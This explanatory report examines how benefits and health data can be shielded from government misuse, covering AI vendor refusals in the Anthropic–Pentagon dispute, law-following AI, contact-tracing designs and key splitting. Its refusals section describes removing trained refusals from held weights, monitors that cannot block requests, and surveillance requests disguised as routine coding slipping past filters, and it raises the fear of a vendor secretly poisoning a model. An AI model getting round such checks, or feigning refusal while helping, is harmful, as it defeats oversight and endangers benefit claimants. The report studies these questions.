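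ICE has run into this problem. More than three months after the government offered to delete the data, copies turned up with half a dozen users. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at the agency, said in a sworn declaration that he knew of no further copies. But he acknowledged that it was hard to promise ICE had found "every possible variation of the file", and said it would delete any others it found.

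The states have even less evidence about what happened to the copy that went to Palantir. When they asked how the government knew that its contractors had purged the data, it answered that the file had gone through a Teams chat and that ICE had deleted it from the chat. Deleting a file from a chat does not remove copies that people have downloaded. The government also produced a redacted conversation in which ICE staff apparently asked Palantir to delete the file. Palantir says it deleted the file, and there is no public evidence that it kept a copy, but the states cannot inspect its computers.

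Information from the January data can also remain in ICE's own records after ICE has deleted every copy of the data, for example if an officer has used it to correct an address. The government said in February that ICE had not used the data in any law enforcement operation. By contrast, ICE had compared the tax addresses with its own list before a court stopped it.

Before sharing Medicaid data, a benefits agency could add invented families to the records, using a different set for each recipient. Companies that rent out mailing lists often include a few invented people at addresses they monitor, so that they notice if a customer uses the list again. If an immigration officer visited one of the agency's invented families, the agency would know whose copy had leaked. This method would not detect leaked copies that nobody had used, and the new director could ask for the list of invented families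 and remove them before exporting the data.

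## Model refusals and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The access rules on Medicaid data failed partly because the officials who wanted the data also controlled the software that protected it. An AI company is outside the agency, so new leaders can't reassign or dismiss its staff. If the company has trained its model to decline certain requests, the director in the benefits example might need the company's cooperation as well. Early in 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits of this kind. Anthropic would not agree to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

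### Four things called a refusal

"Refusal" can mean at least four things. Suppose the director's aide asks the benefits assistant to list every household with a member who lacks legal status.

- With a trained refusal, the model itself declines, because of how the vendor adjusted its weights.
- With a filter, a separate program blocks the request before it reaches the model, or blocks the answer on its way back.
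- With only a usage policy, the aide gets the list and the agency has broken its contract.
- If the vendor withdraws its service, the assistant stops working for everyone, including the caseworkers who pay people's rent.

Who can change each of these depends mainly on where the model runs.

| | Vendor hosts the model | Government hosts the model | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The vendor, by switching to a new version | The vendor trains new versions, and the government decides whether to install them | Anyone with a copy |
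| Filter | The vendor | Usually whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the model |
| Usage policy | The vendor, or both sides by negotiation | The same, but the vendor may not see a breach | The publisher sets licence terms but can't see a breach |
| Withdrawal of service | The vendor can cut off access | The vendor can withhold new versions, but the installed copy may keep working | Nobody can recall the copies |

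People who hold a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. If the vendor has encrypted the weights, a government that hosts the model may not be able to read them, but it still controls the instructions and data the model receives.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these layers differ between Anthropic's products. The commercial version of Claude has filters that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work is "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.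 That leaves training as the only layer that could stop a forbidden request immediately.

Vendors also relax refusals for customers with a good reason. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the agency's work. This was sensible, but a benefits agency under a new director could also tell its vendor that refusals were getting in the way of its mission.

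### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for the Pentagon to allow, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without a human decision.

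In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

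The Pentagon wanted the same terms from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, and an official claimed that one had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The official complained that the two bans had a large grey area, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses or accept Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception. If so, the complaint was reasonable, since an officer may not have time to wait for a company's answer during an operation.

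On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

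### How quickly agencies changed vendor

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems, Homeland Security's leadership ordered staff access to it blocked, and HHS, which holds the Medicaid and TANF data, announced that it would disable its version. A contractor for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. A federal benefits office relying on Claude's refusals could therefore have lost them in about a week because of another department's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance.

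Urwin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* that OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its models could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would host the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Katrina Mulligan, who ran its national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later reached the press.

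Mulligan's general point seems right. A vendor that hosts the model can adjust its filters and cut off access, whereas Anthropic could do neither with a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. This means the Pentagon told judges that it feared Anthropic's control while replacing Anthropic with a company that had more technical control over its model.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

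The government's account of that control changed during the litigation. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to do so. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risks of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers had written that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now worried that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, training it to fail or to follow the company's own moral judgments.

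Anthropic answered that a deployed copy of Claude does not change, and that the company can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model with prompts like those they plan to use, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down its power over Claude, but the government had an equally strong interest in proving that power and offered no evidence against Anthropic's account. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin treated the account as undisputed. It follows that Anthropic could not withdraw a model from the Pentagon's own systems after handing it over.

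Lin set aside the designation under the first of the two laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read that law as covering covert acts, not contract terms that a company defends in public. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. But she did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor, so even where Anthropic won, it could not keep its two limits in force on the government's computers.

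### Influence as a security risk

Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

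At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was more interested in future models than in the installed one. He said the Pentagon would need a new model within three months and that AI would be "totally different" by then, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that neither word required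 a bad motive on this reading.

Anthropic had told the judges that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's influence by keeping an old version, but that version would soon be out of date.

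This reasoning applies directly to trained refusals, which are decisions the vendor makes during training about what the customer's copy will not do. On the majority's reading, a federal agency can treat such a decision as a security risk even if the vendor is honest about it and means well. The court allowed the government to remove the company, but it did not order Anthropic to remove any refusal or make refusals illegal. Anyone who wants refusals to restrain a new leadership is relying on the vendor's independence, which the court accepted as a reason for exclusion.

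The same reading could cover every AI company, because all of them shape their models by training. Anthropic differed from the others because it had rejected a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her prediction is persuasive even if her reading of the statute turns out to be wrong. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, and few vendors could ignore a threat of that size.

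Judges usually defer to the military on national security, so a benefits agency might find a similar designation harder to defend. But the 2018 law gives its powers to the heads of executive agencies generally, not just to the Pentagon. The director in the benefits example runs a state agency and would not need a designation, since a state can end the contract and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the first law, which has a narrower definition, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and moved against the company only when it rejected the contract term. Lin answered a similar argument by saying that the two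 limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The timing can't show why the government acted, because Amodei rejected the term and criticised the government's position in the same public statement.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

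### What the benefits assistant could refuse

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its vendor, and the vendor keeps its refusals. The director's staff still need very little from the model.

| What the staff want | Do they need a language model? | What might make the request look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current address in one file | No | Nothing, because a payment letter needs the same address |
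| All files with no Social Security number | No, if the database has a field for it | Very little, because caseworkers follow up missing documents |
| A guess at each household's legal status, based on caseworkers' notes | Yes, or about 33,000 hours of reading | The scale, and the fact that no claim is waiting for a decision |
| A letter to the immigration service with the list attached | No | The stated purpose |

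A request to check an address looks the same whether the answer will lead to a payment or an arrest. The model receives a case number and a question, which don't identify who will read the answer. An ordinary database query can answer the first two requests, so a refusal by the model would not slow anyone down.

A refusal is most useful for the third request, because without the model the director would again need a hundred caseworkers for two months. But this holds only if every other capable model the director could buy or download also refused.

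The vendor would also have trouble training such a refusal, because the assistant has to discuss immigration status all day to help determine eligibility. If caseworkers ask one question about each of 2,000 files a day and the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of the time, 20 families a day will wait longer for help. The agency would complain, and the vendor would probably make the model more willing to answer.

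Anthropic's limits might not have covered this case. Its policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of "Americans", so a search for people without legal status could fall outside the ban, even though many of the files searched also describe their citizen children. Anthropic's commercial terms are stricter, but a vendor that wanted to protect benefit claimants would have to write a rule that covers them specifically.

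### Tests of surveillance requests

Researchers have begun to test how models respond to requests that would help a government watch or repress people. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests based on Andrew Hall's *Dictatorship Eval*, divided equally among eight categories, including election manipulation, ethnic persecution and the "surveillance state". The researchers put the requests to models in English, and to Chinese-developed models in Chinese as well. They used a separate set of 144 political requests, in English, Chinese and French, to test whether models still refuse when a request is deliberately reworded.

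There are only twelve surveillance requests, so one changed answer moves a model's refusal rate in that category by more than eight percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The requests also concern openly authoritarian projects, and a model that refuses to design a surveillance state may still agree to look up a person's address.

The study's broader claim, stated in its subtitle, is that authoritarian information control reproduces itself in the guardrails of language models. If this is right, a government with power over a vendor can have it train refusals into a model as well as remove them. The director's successor might buy an assistant that refuses to tell claimants how to appeal.

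*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), an exploratory case study, found that an answer can contain the language of a refusal and still give substantial practical help. A test that counts such answers as refusals will make the model look safer than it is. According to the study, people can also present surveillance work as neutral infrastructure design, coding or data analysis, which may not trigger filters trained on openly harmful language. The staff of a benefits agency would not need to disguise their requests, since data analysis is part of their normal work.

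Neither study measures how a model behaves inside a benefits agency's own software. A useful test would give the model invented case files and ask for the same information in two settings, one where it is needed to make a payment and one where an immigration officer has requested it. The researchers could then remove the sentence that reveals the purpose and see whether the model still refused any requests.

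### Whether a company should bind an elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. His accusation raises a serious democratic objection. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop a defence secretary who breaks the law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), an advocacy group, disagreed with Lin's decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

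The objection is easier to see with the politics reversed. A new government might win an election on a promise to extend benefits to refugees, then find that its predecessor bought an assistant trained to refuse refugees' claims. Many people who admired Anthropic's position would say that the vendor should change the model or leave. An outgoing government could also choose such a vendor to constrain the next one. A legislature normally has to entrench a rule in public, and a later legislature can repeal it.

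Anthropic replied that it was not binding anybody. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. Officials have also refused orders, and few people would say that William Lane Austin usurped the president's authority when he opposed opening the census records to the FBI. If a language model replaces caseworkers who might have refused, the model's refusals restore some of the friction that the agency has lost.

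The comparison with caseworkers is limited because caseworkers decide separately. Among a hundred caseworkers, some will refuse and others won't, and each is accountable for that choice. A trained refusal applies one company's decision in every office that uses the model, and the people who made that decision may never have met a claimant.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the government has alternatives. When it can easily change vendor, as the Pentagon did, a company's refusal hardly threatens democracy but also provides little protection. If all the capable vendors refused the same thing and no public model could do it, the protection would be strong, but so would the democratic objection, because a few companies would be deciding what an elected government could do.

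Anthropic's two arguments for its limits do not apply equally well to the benefits agency. The first is that the model is unreliable. Suppliers commonly give customers such warnings, and engineers can check whether they are true. This argument would not help the agency much, because a model can read a case file well enough to endanger the family in it. The second argument, that the law is outdated, is more relevant, since benefits law took shape when reading 400,000 files was impractical. But a company relying on it would be filling a gap that a legislature left, possibly on purpose.

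### Models that follow the law

One way to avoid giving companies this power is to tie the model to the law. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents, models that carry out tasks for someone, to refuse illegal actions even when breaking the law would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines the proposal and its basis in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. That law assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit by having subordinates break the law for it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places such ideas in an emerging field called legal alignment, and argues that society cannot wait for a solution or assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

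A law-following model largely answers the democratic objection, because elected legislatures make the law and can change it. It is also close to the contract for "all lawful uses" that the Pentagon asked for. Both allow only lawful uses, but they differ over who decides whether a use is lawful at the moment of the request.

Some cases would be fairly clear. An agent preparing CMS's accidental second transfer of Medicaid data to ICE could have compared the file with the court's injunction and stopped. An agent could also have stopped the IRS from accepting "Unknown Address" as an address. In both cases the agent would apply a rule that courts had already stated or that was plain from the statute, and officials who wanted to overrule it would have to do so openly.

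The bulk searches in SAVE are a harder case. An agent that followed court orders would have refused a state's upload in July, after the June 2026 judgment, and accepted the same upload in October, after the Supreme Court's stay. It would have been right both times, but a naturalised citizen with an outdated Social Security file faced the same risk on both dates. Before June no court had ruled on the merits, so the agent would have had to choose between the plaintiffs' reading of the statute and the government's.

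The director's lawyers would probably write a memo stating that the request was lawful. If the agent accepts such memos, it will refuse only directors who fail to get one. If it rejects them, a model is overruling the officials whose job is to interpret the law, and it may be wrong. As a compromise, the agent could stop and ask for something the director cannot produce alone, such as a court order. But the law often doesn't require a court order, and an agent that insisted on one in those cases would be adding its own requirement.

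The proposal offers the least protection when the legislature agrees with the new leadership. After Congress lifted census confidentiality in 1942, a law-following model would have had no grounds to withhold the names of Japanese Americans from the Treasury. The director's allies could likewise amend the benefits law, and the assistant would then have to help. A developer could tell the model to refuse to follow laws that violate basic rights, but someone at the company would have to decide which laws those are, and the democratic objection would apply again.

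Installed models also pose a practical difficulty, because a deployed copy does not change and has no information about laws passed after its training. The agency has to supply new statutes and rulings along with its instructions, and the director could supply favorable ones and leave out an injunction. A court could send its orders directly to the assistant through a channel the agency can't edit, but the director would still choose which model the agency runs.

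## Systems built to keep records apart

The new director of the benefits agency can choose the model, edit the access rules and command the staff, but can only search records that exist and that someone will hand over. Under architectural separation, engineers therefore avoid collecting some records, delete others early, or store them with people the director doesn't control. In spring 2020, engineers had to decide how far to take this approach because governments wanted phone apps that could find people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. The apps differed considerably in what police could later get from them.

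### Contact tracing without a central list

Health workers trace contacts by asking an infected person whom they have met. This is slow, and people can't name the strangers they sat near on a bus. Phones can help because they detect each other by Bluetooth, a short-range radio. The simplest design would send a record of every encounter to a government server, which would hold a record of who had met whom across the country.

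Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, designed a system called DP-3T that warns people without creating that record. The basic version works like this:

1. Each phone picks a random secret number, the seed. Every day it puts the seed through a hash function to get the next day's seed. Nobody can work backwards to an earlier day.
2. The phone calculates a batch of codes from the day's seed and broadcasts them one at a time in random order. If it changes code every 15 minutes, it uses 96 a day.
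3. Other phones nearby store the codes they receive, with the date and the signal strength, and delete them after 14 days.
4. When someone tests positive, the health authority authorises them to upload the seed from their first infectious day. Their phone then picks a new random seed, so that nobody can use the old one to recognise it later.
5. Every phone downloads the seeds of infected people, recalculates their codes and looks for matches among the codes it has stored. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

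Suppose Amina and Ben, who are strangers, sit close together on a train for half an hour. Ben's phone stores two or three of Amina's codes. When she tests positive and uploads her seed, his phone uses it to recreate those codes, finds the match and warns him, without naming her or the train. The server receives her seed and a date but nothing about Ben.

Police who seized the server would find only a random-looking number and a date for each person who had reported an infection. The designers wrote that nobody could force the server's operator to hand over other data, because the server had none. Police could learn more by unlocking two people's phones and checking whether the two had been near each other in the past fortnight, but they would need to suspect both people already.

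Apple and Google built a very similar system into their phones that used a new random key each day instead of the chain of hashes. Most European countries and American states adopted it or something like it. A health ministry that wanted its app to collect more would have needed the two companies to change their software, so a new government would have found the design hard to alter. This dependence also gave the two companies a large say over public health policy.

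DP-3T is an example of data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose requires. *Covid-19 and contact tracing apps* (2020), a review of European law, recommended meeting the purpose limitation rule this way, by collecting data with little potential for other uses. The drawback was that health officials couldn't use DP-3T to find places where infections were spreading, and researchers got no data from it to study the epidemic. Troncoso and colleagues deliberately ruled out both uses.

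People who tested positive had less protection than everyone else. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) argues that the protocol leaks too much about them, since anyone can recalculate their codes from a published seed. A government with Bluetooth receivers in every station could record every passing code, wait for the seeds, and retrace infected people's journeys. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged this risk and offered a second version, in which each code has its own seed. The server publishes only a filter that phones use to check codes they have already stored, which makes the codes much harder to link. Users can also leave out codes from particular times, such as Monday morning. The second version needs larger downloads.

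### What police got from TraceTogether and Luca

Singapore's app, TraceTogether, relied more on a central server than DP-3T did. The server issued the codes that phones broadcast and linked each code to a registered user. Records of encounters stayed on each phone until its owner tested positive and uploaded them. The authorities could then match the codes to names, which the operators of a DP-3T server could not do.

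In January 2021 ministers told parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand data from anyone. Police had done so once, after a murder in May 2020, according to a speech by a home affairs minister (Tan, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). They got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

The government promised to restrict police use by law and introduced an urgent bill on 1 February. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, the new rules limited police to seven categories of crime: terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, weapons, drugs and escape from custody. Officials who broke the rules faced up to two years in prison and a fine of S$20,000. The leader of the opposition called the government's admission belated and found it hard to understand how such an efficient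 government had overlooked the police powers.

The law narrowed those powers but also gave police a clear right to use health data for some investigations. Several members of parliament wanted the law to cover more offences, including those against vulnerable people. Tan refused, but a later parliament could add offences without changing the app.

Many bars and restaurants in Germany used a private app called Luca, which recorded the name, address, phone number and length of stay of customers who checked in (The Local, 2022). In November 2021, a man died in a fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors persuaded the local health office to obtain data on 21 people.

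Luca encrypted these records, and its developer said that it could not read them and regularly turned down police requests. Health offices could decrypt them only after an infection at the venue. In a statement quoted by TheBlaze, the developer said the health office had "probably simulated an infection" at the request of the police or under pressure from them, with the restaurant's consent. If that is right, the encryption worked as intended, and the police got the data because the health office and the restaurant both cooperated.

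The Mainz prosecutors admitted they had no legal basis for the request. They expressed regret and promised to stop using Luca data, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). A preliminary investigation found no other cases, and the data protection authority opened an inquiry. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reported that politicians feared the affair would help groups that opposed all pandemic restrictions.

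The systems' designs were a better guide than the law to what a determined investigator could get. Singapore's police found nothing despite having legal authority, while police in Mainz obtained 21 people's details without it.

| System | What the central server held | Whose help police needed to name a person's contacts |
|---|---|---|
| DP-3T | Seeds of people who had reported an infection | The owners of both phones, or someone able to unlock them |
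| TraceTogether | Links between codes and registered users, and encounters uploaded by infected people | Government staff, and the phone's owner if the encounters were still on the phone |
| Luca | Encrypted names, addresses and visits | The health office and the venue |

### Food assistance records held by the states

Unlike contact tracing, benefit payments can't work without names. Different bodies can still hold the records, as in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps more than 42 million Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and keep the applications. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises the states, and for years it reviewed only samples of cases. Applicants' details had always stayed with the states, according to WBHM's *States sue USDA over efforts to gather food stamp data*.

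On 6 May 2025 USDA demanded the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received SNAP since January 2020, along with the benefits they had received. It told states to "work through their processors", the companies that handle the payment cards, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Getting the data from processors could have been easier than collecting files from 53 agencies, because a company that runs cards for several states has all their records in a similar format. Card transactions can also show where a household shops, which helps to locate someone whose address is out of date.

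But the processors worked for the states, and USDA needed the states to authorise them. USDA warned that states could face penalties if they didn't. In June it published a system of records notice with broad routine uses. If a record pointed to a possible violation of any law, USDA could send it to the appropriate agency, "whether Federal, foreign, State, local, or tribal". USDA later said it would remove foreign governments from that list.

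The Justice Department counted 28 jurisdictions that handed over their data promptly. Even willing states could not always comply quickly. The Texas agency told USDA it would need eight to ten weeks after getting answers to its questions.

Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued on 28 July, and Pennsylvania joined later. Nevada was one of the plaintiffs but had given USDA everything by 12 August. On 20 August USDA threatened to withhold up to $338 million a quarter from California and $134 million from Illinois. For at least 17 of the 22 plaintiffs, the threatened cut was all or nearly all of the federal money at stake, and state officials said they would have to reduce the staff who process applications.

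Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily stopped USDA from acting on these threats in September 2025 and issued a longer injunction in October. She excluded Nevada, which no longer faced a penalty. Under the SNAP Act, states may give household information only to people who administer or enforce SNAP or other assistance programmes, and only for that work. USDA's notice listed routine uses that went beyond this. Routine uses normally make a disclosure easier to defend, but these gave the states a reason to refuse, because the Act probably forbade them to hand over the records for such uses.

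USDA demanded the data again on 24 November, this time also asking for household members' immigration status, income and assets. It offered a protocol for handling the data and in December gave the states two weeks to agree to it. On 26 February 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion* (2026), Chesney ruled that her first injunction did not cover the new demand. But the SNAP Act makes federal inspection subject to protocols that both sides have agreed, and she found that USDA's draft would make the department a "conduit" for passing data to recipients whom the law excludes. She again barred USDA from withholding the money, as Mealey's *USDA SNAP Data Request Blocked In Part Over Statutory Limitations* (2026) reported.

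These victories give the states only limited legal protection. Chesney also held that a state may not reject a reasonable protocol and that USDA may take copies of the records instead of inspecting them at the state's offices. She thought the rules on computer matching would apply only once USDA compared the records with another agency's. If USDA limits its notice and protocol to uses that the SNAP Act allows, the states will probably have to send the data.

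USDA made a third request on 15 May 2026. In June the Justice Department sued Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Minnesota for five years of applicant data. According to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*, a judge paused the Michigan case so that the California court could rule first on the same "core legal issue". More than a year after USDA's first demand, the states that had refused were still refusing, but the dispute had no final judgment.

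### Whether a second government makes a difference

IRS staff resisted for about five months before the agency sent ICE any addresses, and advisers to the health secretary overruled the Medicaid staff who objected to sharing data. The states resisted much longer because the president can't dismiss a governor, and because USDA's threat to cut their funding gave them a strong claim in court. People who received food assistance had much less power. Some sued in Washington, D.C., with privacy and hunger relief groups, but the judge refused to stop the data collection, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Judge blocks USDA from collecting data about SNAP applicants in 21 states*.

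In Minnesota, which side had to sue depended on whether the federal government already had the records. The state has refused to send USDA its SNAP files, so the federal government had to sue Minnesota. But the state had already been giving HHS data on families that receive TANF cash assistance, and when HHS planned to share those records more widely, Minnesota had to sue HHS (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison sues Trump administration to protect Minnesota residents’ personal information*, 2026). Some families receive both benefits, so HHS may already have details about them that Minnesota is withholding from USDA.

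Moving a file to a federal agency can also expose it to other laws. Section 1360(b) of the immigration code, which the judge in the Medicaid case relied on, might apply to USDA's copy of a file, though it does not cover the state's own. The government would then have to explain why that section overrides the limits in the SNAP Act.

Separation between governments therefore worked better than separation inside one, but only where the two governments disagreed. It did not protect families in the 28 jurisdictions that complied. It would not protect families in the benefits example either, because the new director runs the state agency and wants the search, so protecting them would require separation within the state.

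### Yes-or-no eligibility answers

A benefits agency usually copies an applicant's papers to answer a few questions, such as whether she has a suitable immigration status and earns less than the limit. An independent status office could check the papers instead and tell the agency only yes or no. If the director later demanded everything the agency held, it would have only those answers to hand over, not the visas, passports or case histories behind them.

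A "no" would still be sensitive, because a list of people who received one would be a reasonable starting point for a deportation list. It would be a poor deportation list on its own since, like the emergency-care marker in Medicaid, it would cover people with several kinds of lawful status as well as people with none. The payment can also reveal the answer. If a household of four receives benefits for three, one member probably didn't qualify.

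A series of yes-or-no questions can reveal a person's income almost exactly. Suppose the tax agency will say whether a person's monthly income is below any amount the benefits agency chooses, and the income is between $0 and $10,240. The benefits agency can ask first about $5,120, then keep asking about the midpoint of the range that remains. Ten questions narrow the income to a range of $10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To prevent this, the tax agency would have to answer only about the actual eligibility limit.

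An office that checks a person's status for a benefits agency also learns that the person is asking for help. SAVE returned a short result to the state, while Homeland Security received much more information about the person. To avoid this, the status office could give the applicant a digitally signed certificate that says "eligible until 30 June". The benefits agency could verify the signature without contacting the status office, which would not know where the applicant had used the certificate. People without smartphones could carry the certificate as a printed code.

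Errors would be harder to correct under this system. A caseworker who can see an old student visa and a new citizenship certificate can often work out what went wrong. If she sees only "no", she has to send the family to another office, and they may wait weeks for money they are entitled to.

### Keeping papers for a shorter time

The status office would itself hold everyone's immigration papers, which would make it an attractive target for the director's allies. It could reduce this risk by returning or deleting the papers soon after each decision, much as DP-3T deletes data after 14 days.

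Suppose each of the 400,000 households renews its claim once a year, with renewals spread evenly over the year, and the office deletes the papers 30 days after each decision. On any given day it holds papers from about 33,000 households, or 8 per cent. If someone demanded the papers without warning, the office would have none to hand over for the other 92 per cent. But a new director could quietly cancel the deletions, and within a year the office would have papers from every household still claiming.

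The law may not allow such a short period. States must keep the records needed to show that they are running SNAP properly, and a family that appeals against a refusal needs the evidence too. The office could keep papers for contested cases and for a random 1 per cent of households, encrypted so that only auditors could read them. The 4,000 files in the random sample would be enough to estimate how often the office made mistakes.

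### Splitting a key among five holders

The agency could encrypt its older files and divide the decryption key so that no single person can use it. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets the agency choose how many key holders must agree to unlock the files. If the agency instead placed the whole key abroad, access would depend on one foreign holder.

Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The agency picks a curve that equals 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each holder a different point on it.

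| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can work back to the key. Their shares rise by 5 and then by 7, so the step before was 3, and the key is 10 minus 3, or 7. Holders 1 and 2 know only that the curve passes through 10 and 15, and such a curve could start at any number. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares give no information about the key.

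The mathematics guarantees that three holders must take part, but not that they are independent. Here are two ways to choose them for the benefits agency.

| Holder | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency's security chief (governor can dismiss) | Agency's security chief (governor can dismiss) |
| 2 | State technology office (governor can dismiss) | State technology office (governor can dismiss) |
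| 3 | Governor's budget office (governor can dismiss) | Elected state auditor |
| 4 | Welfare department's lawyer (governor can dismiss) | State supreme court |
| 5 | Elected state auditor | Legal aid organisation |

In the first arrangement, the governor controls four holders and needs only three. If the security chief refuses, the other three can open the files without her. If the lawyer also refuses, the governor can replace them both, and their successors inherit any shares kept in office safes. The refusals would then delay the governor only until the successors are appointed. But if the security chief and the lawyer destroyed their shares before leaving, the governor would have only two shares and would need the auditor's.

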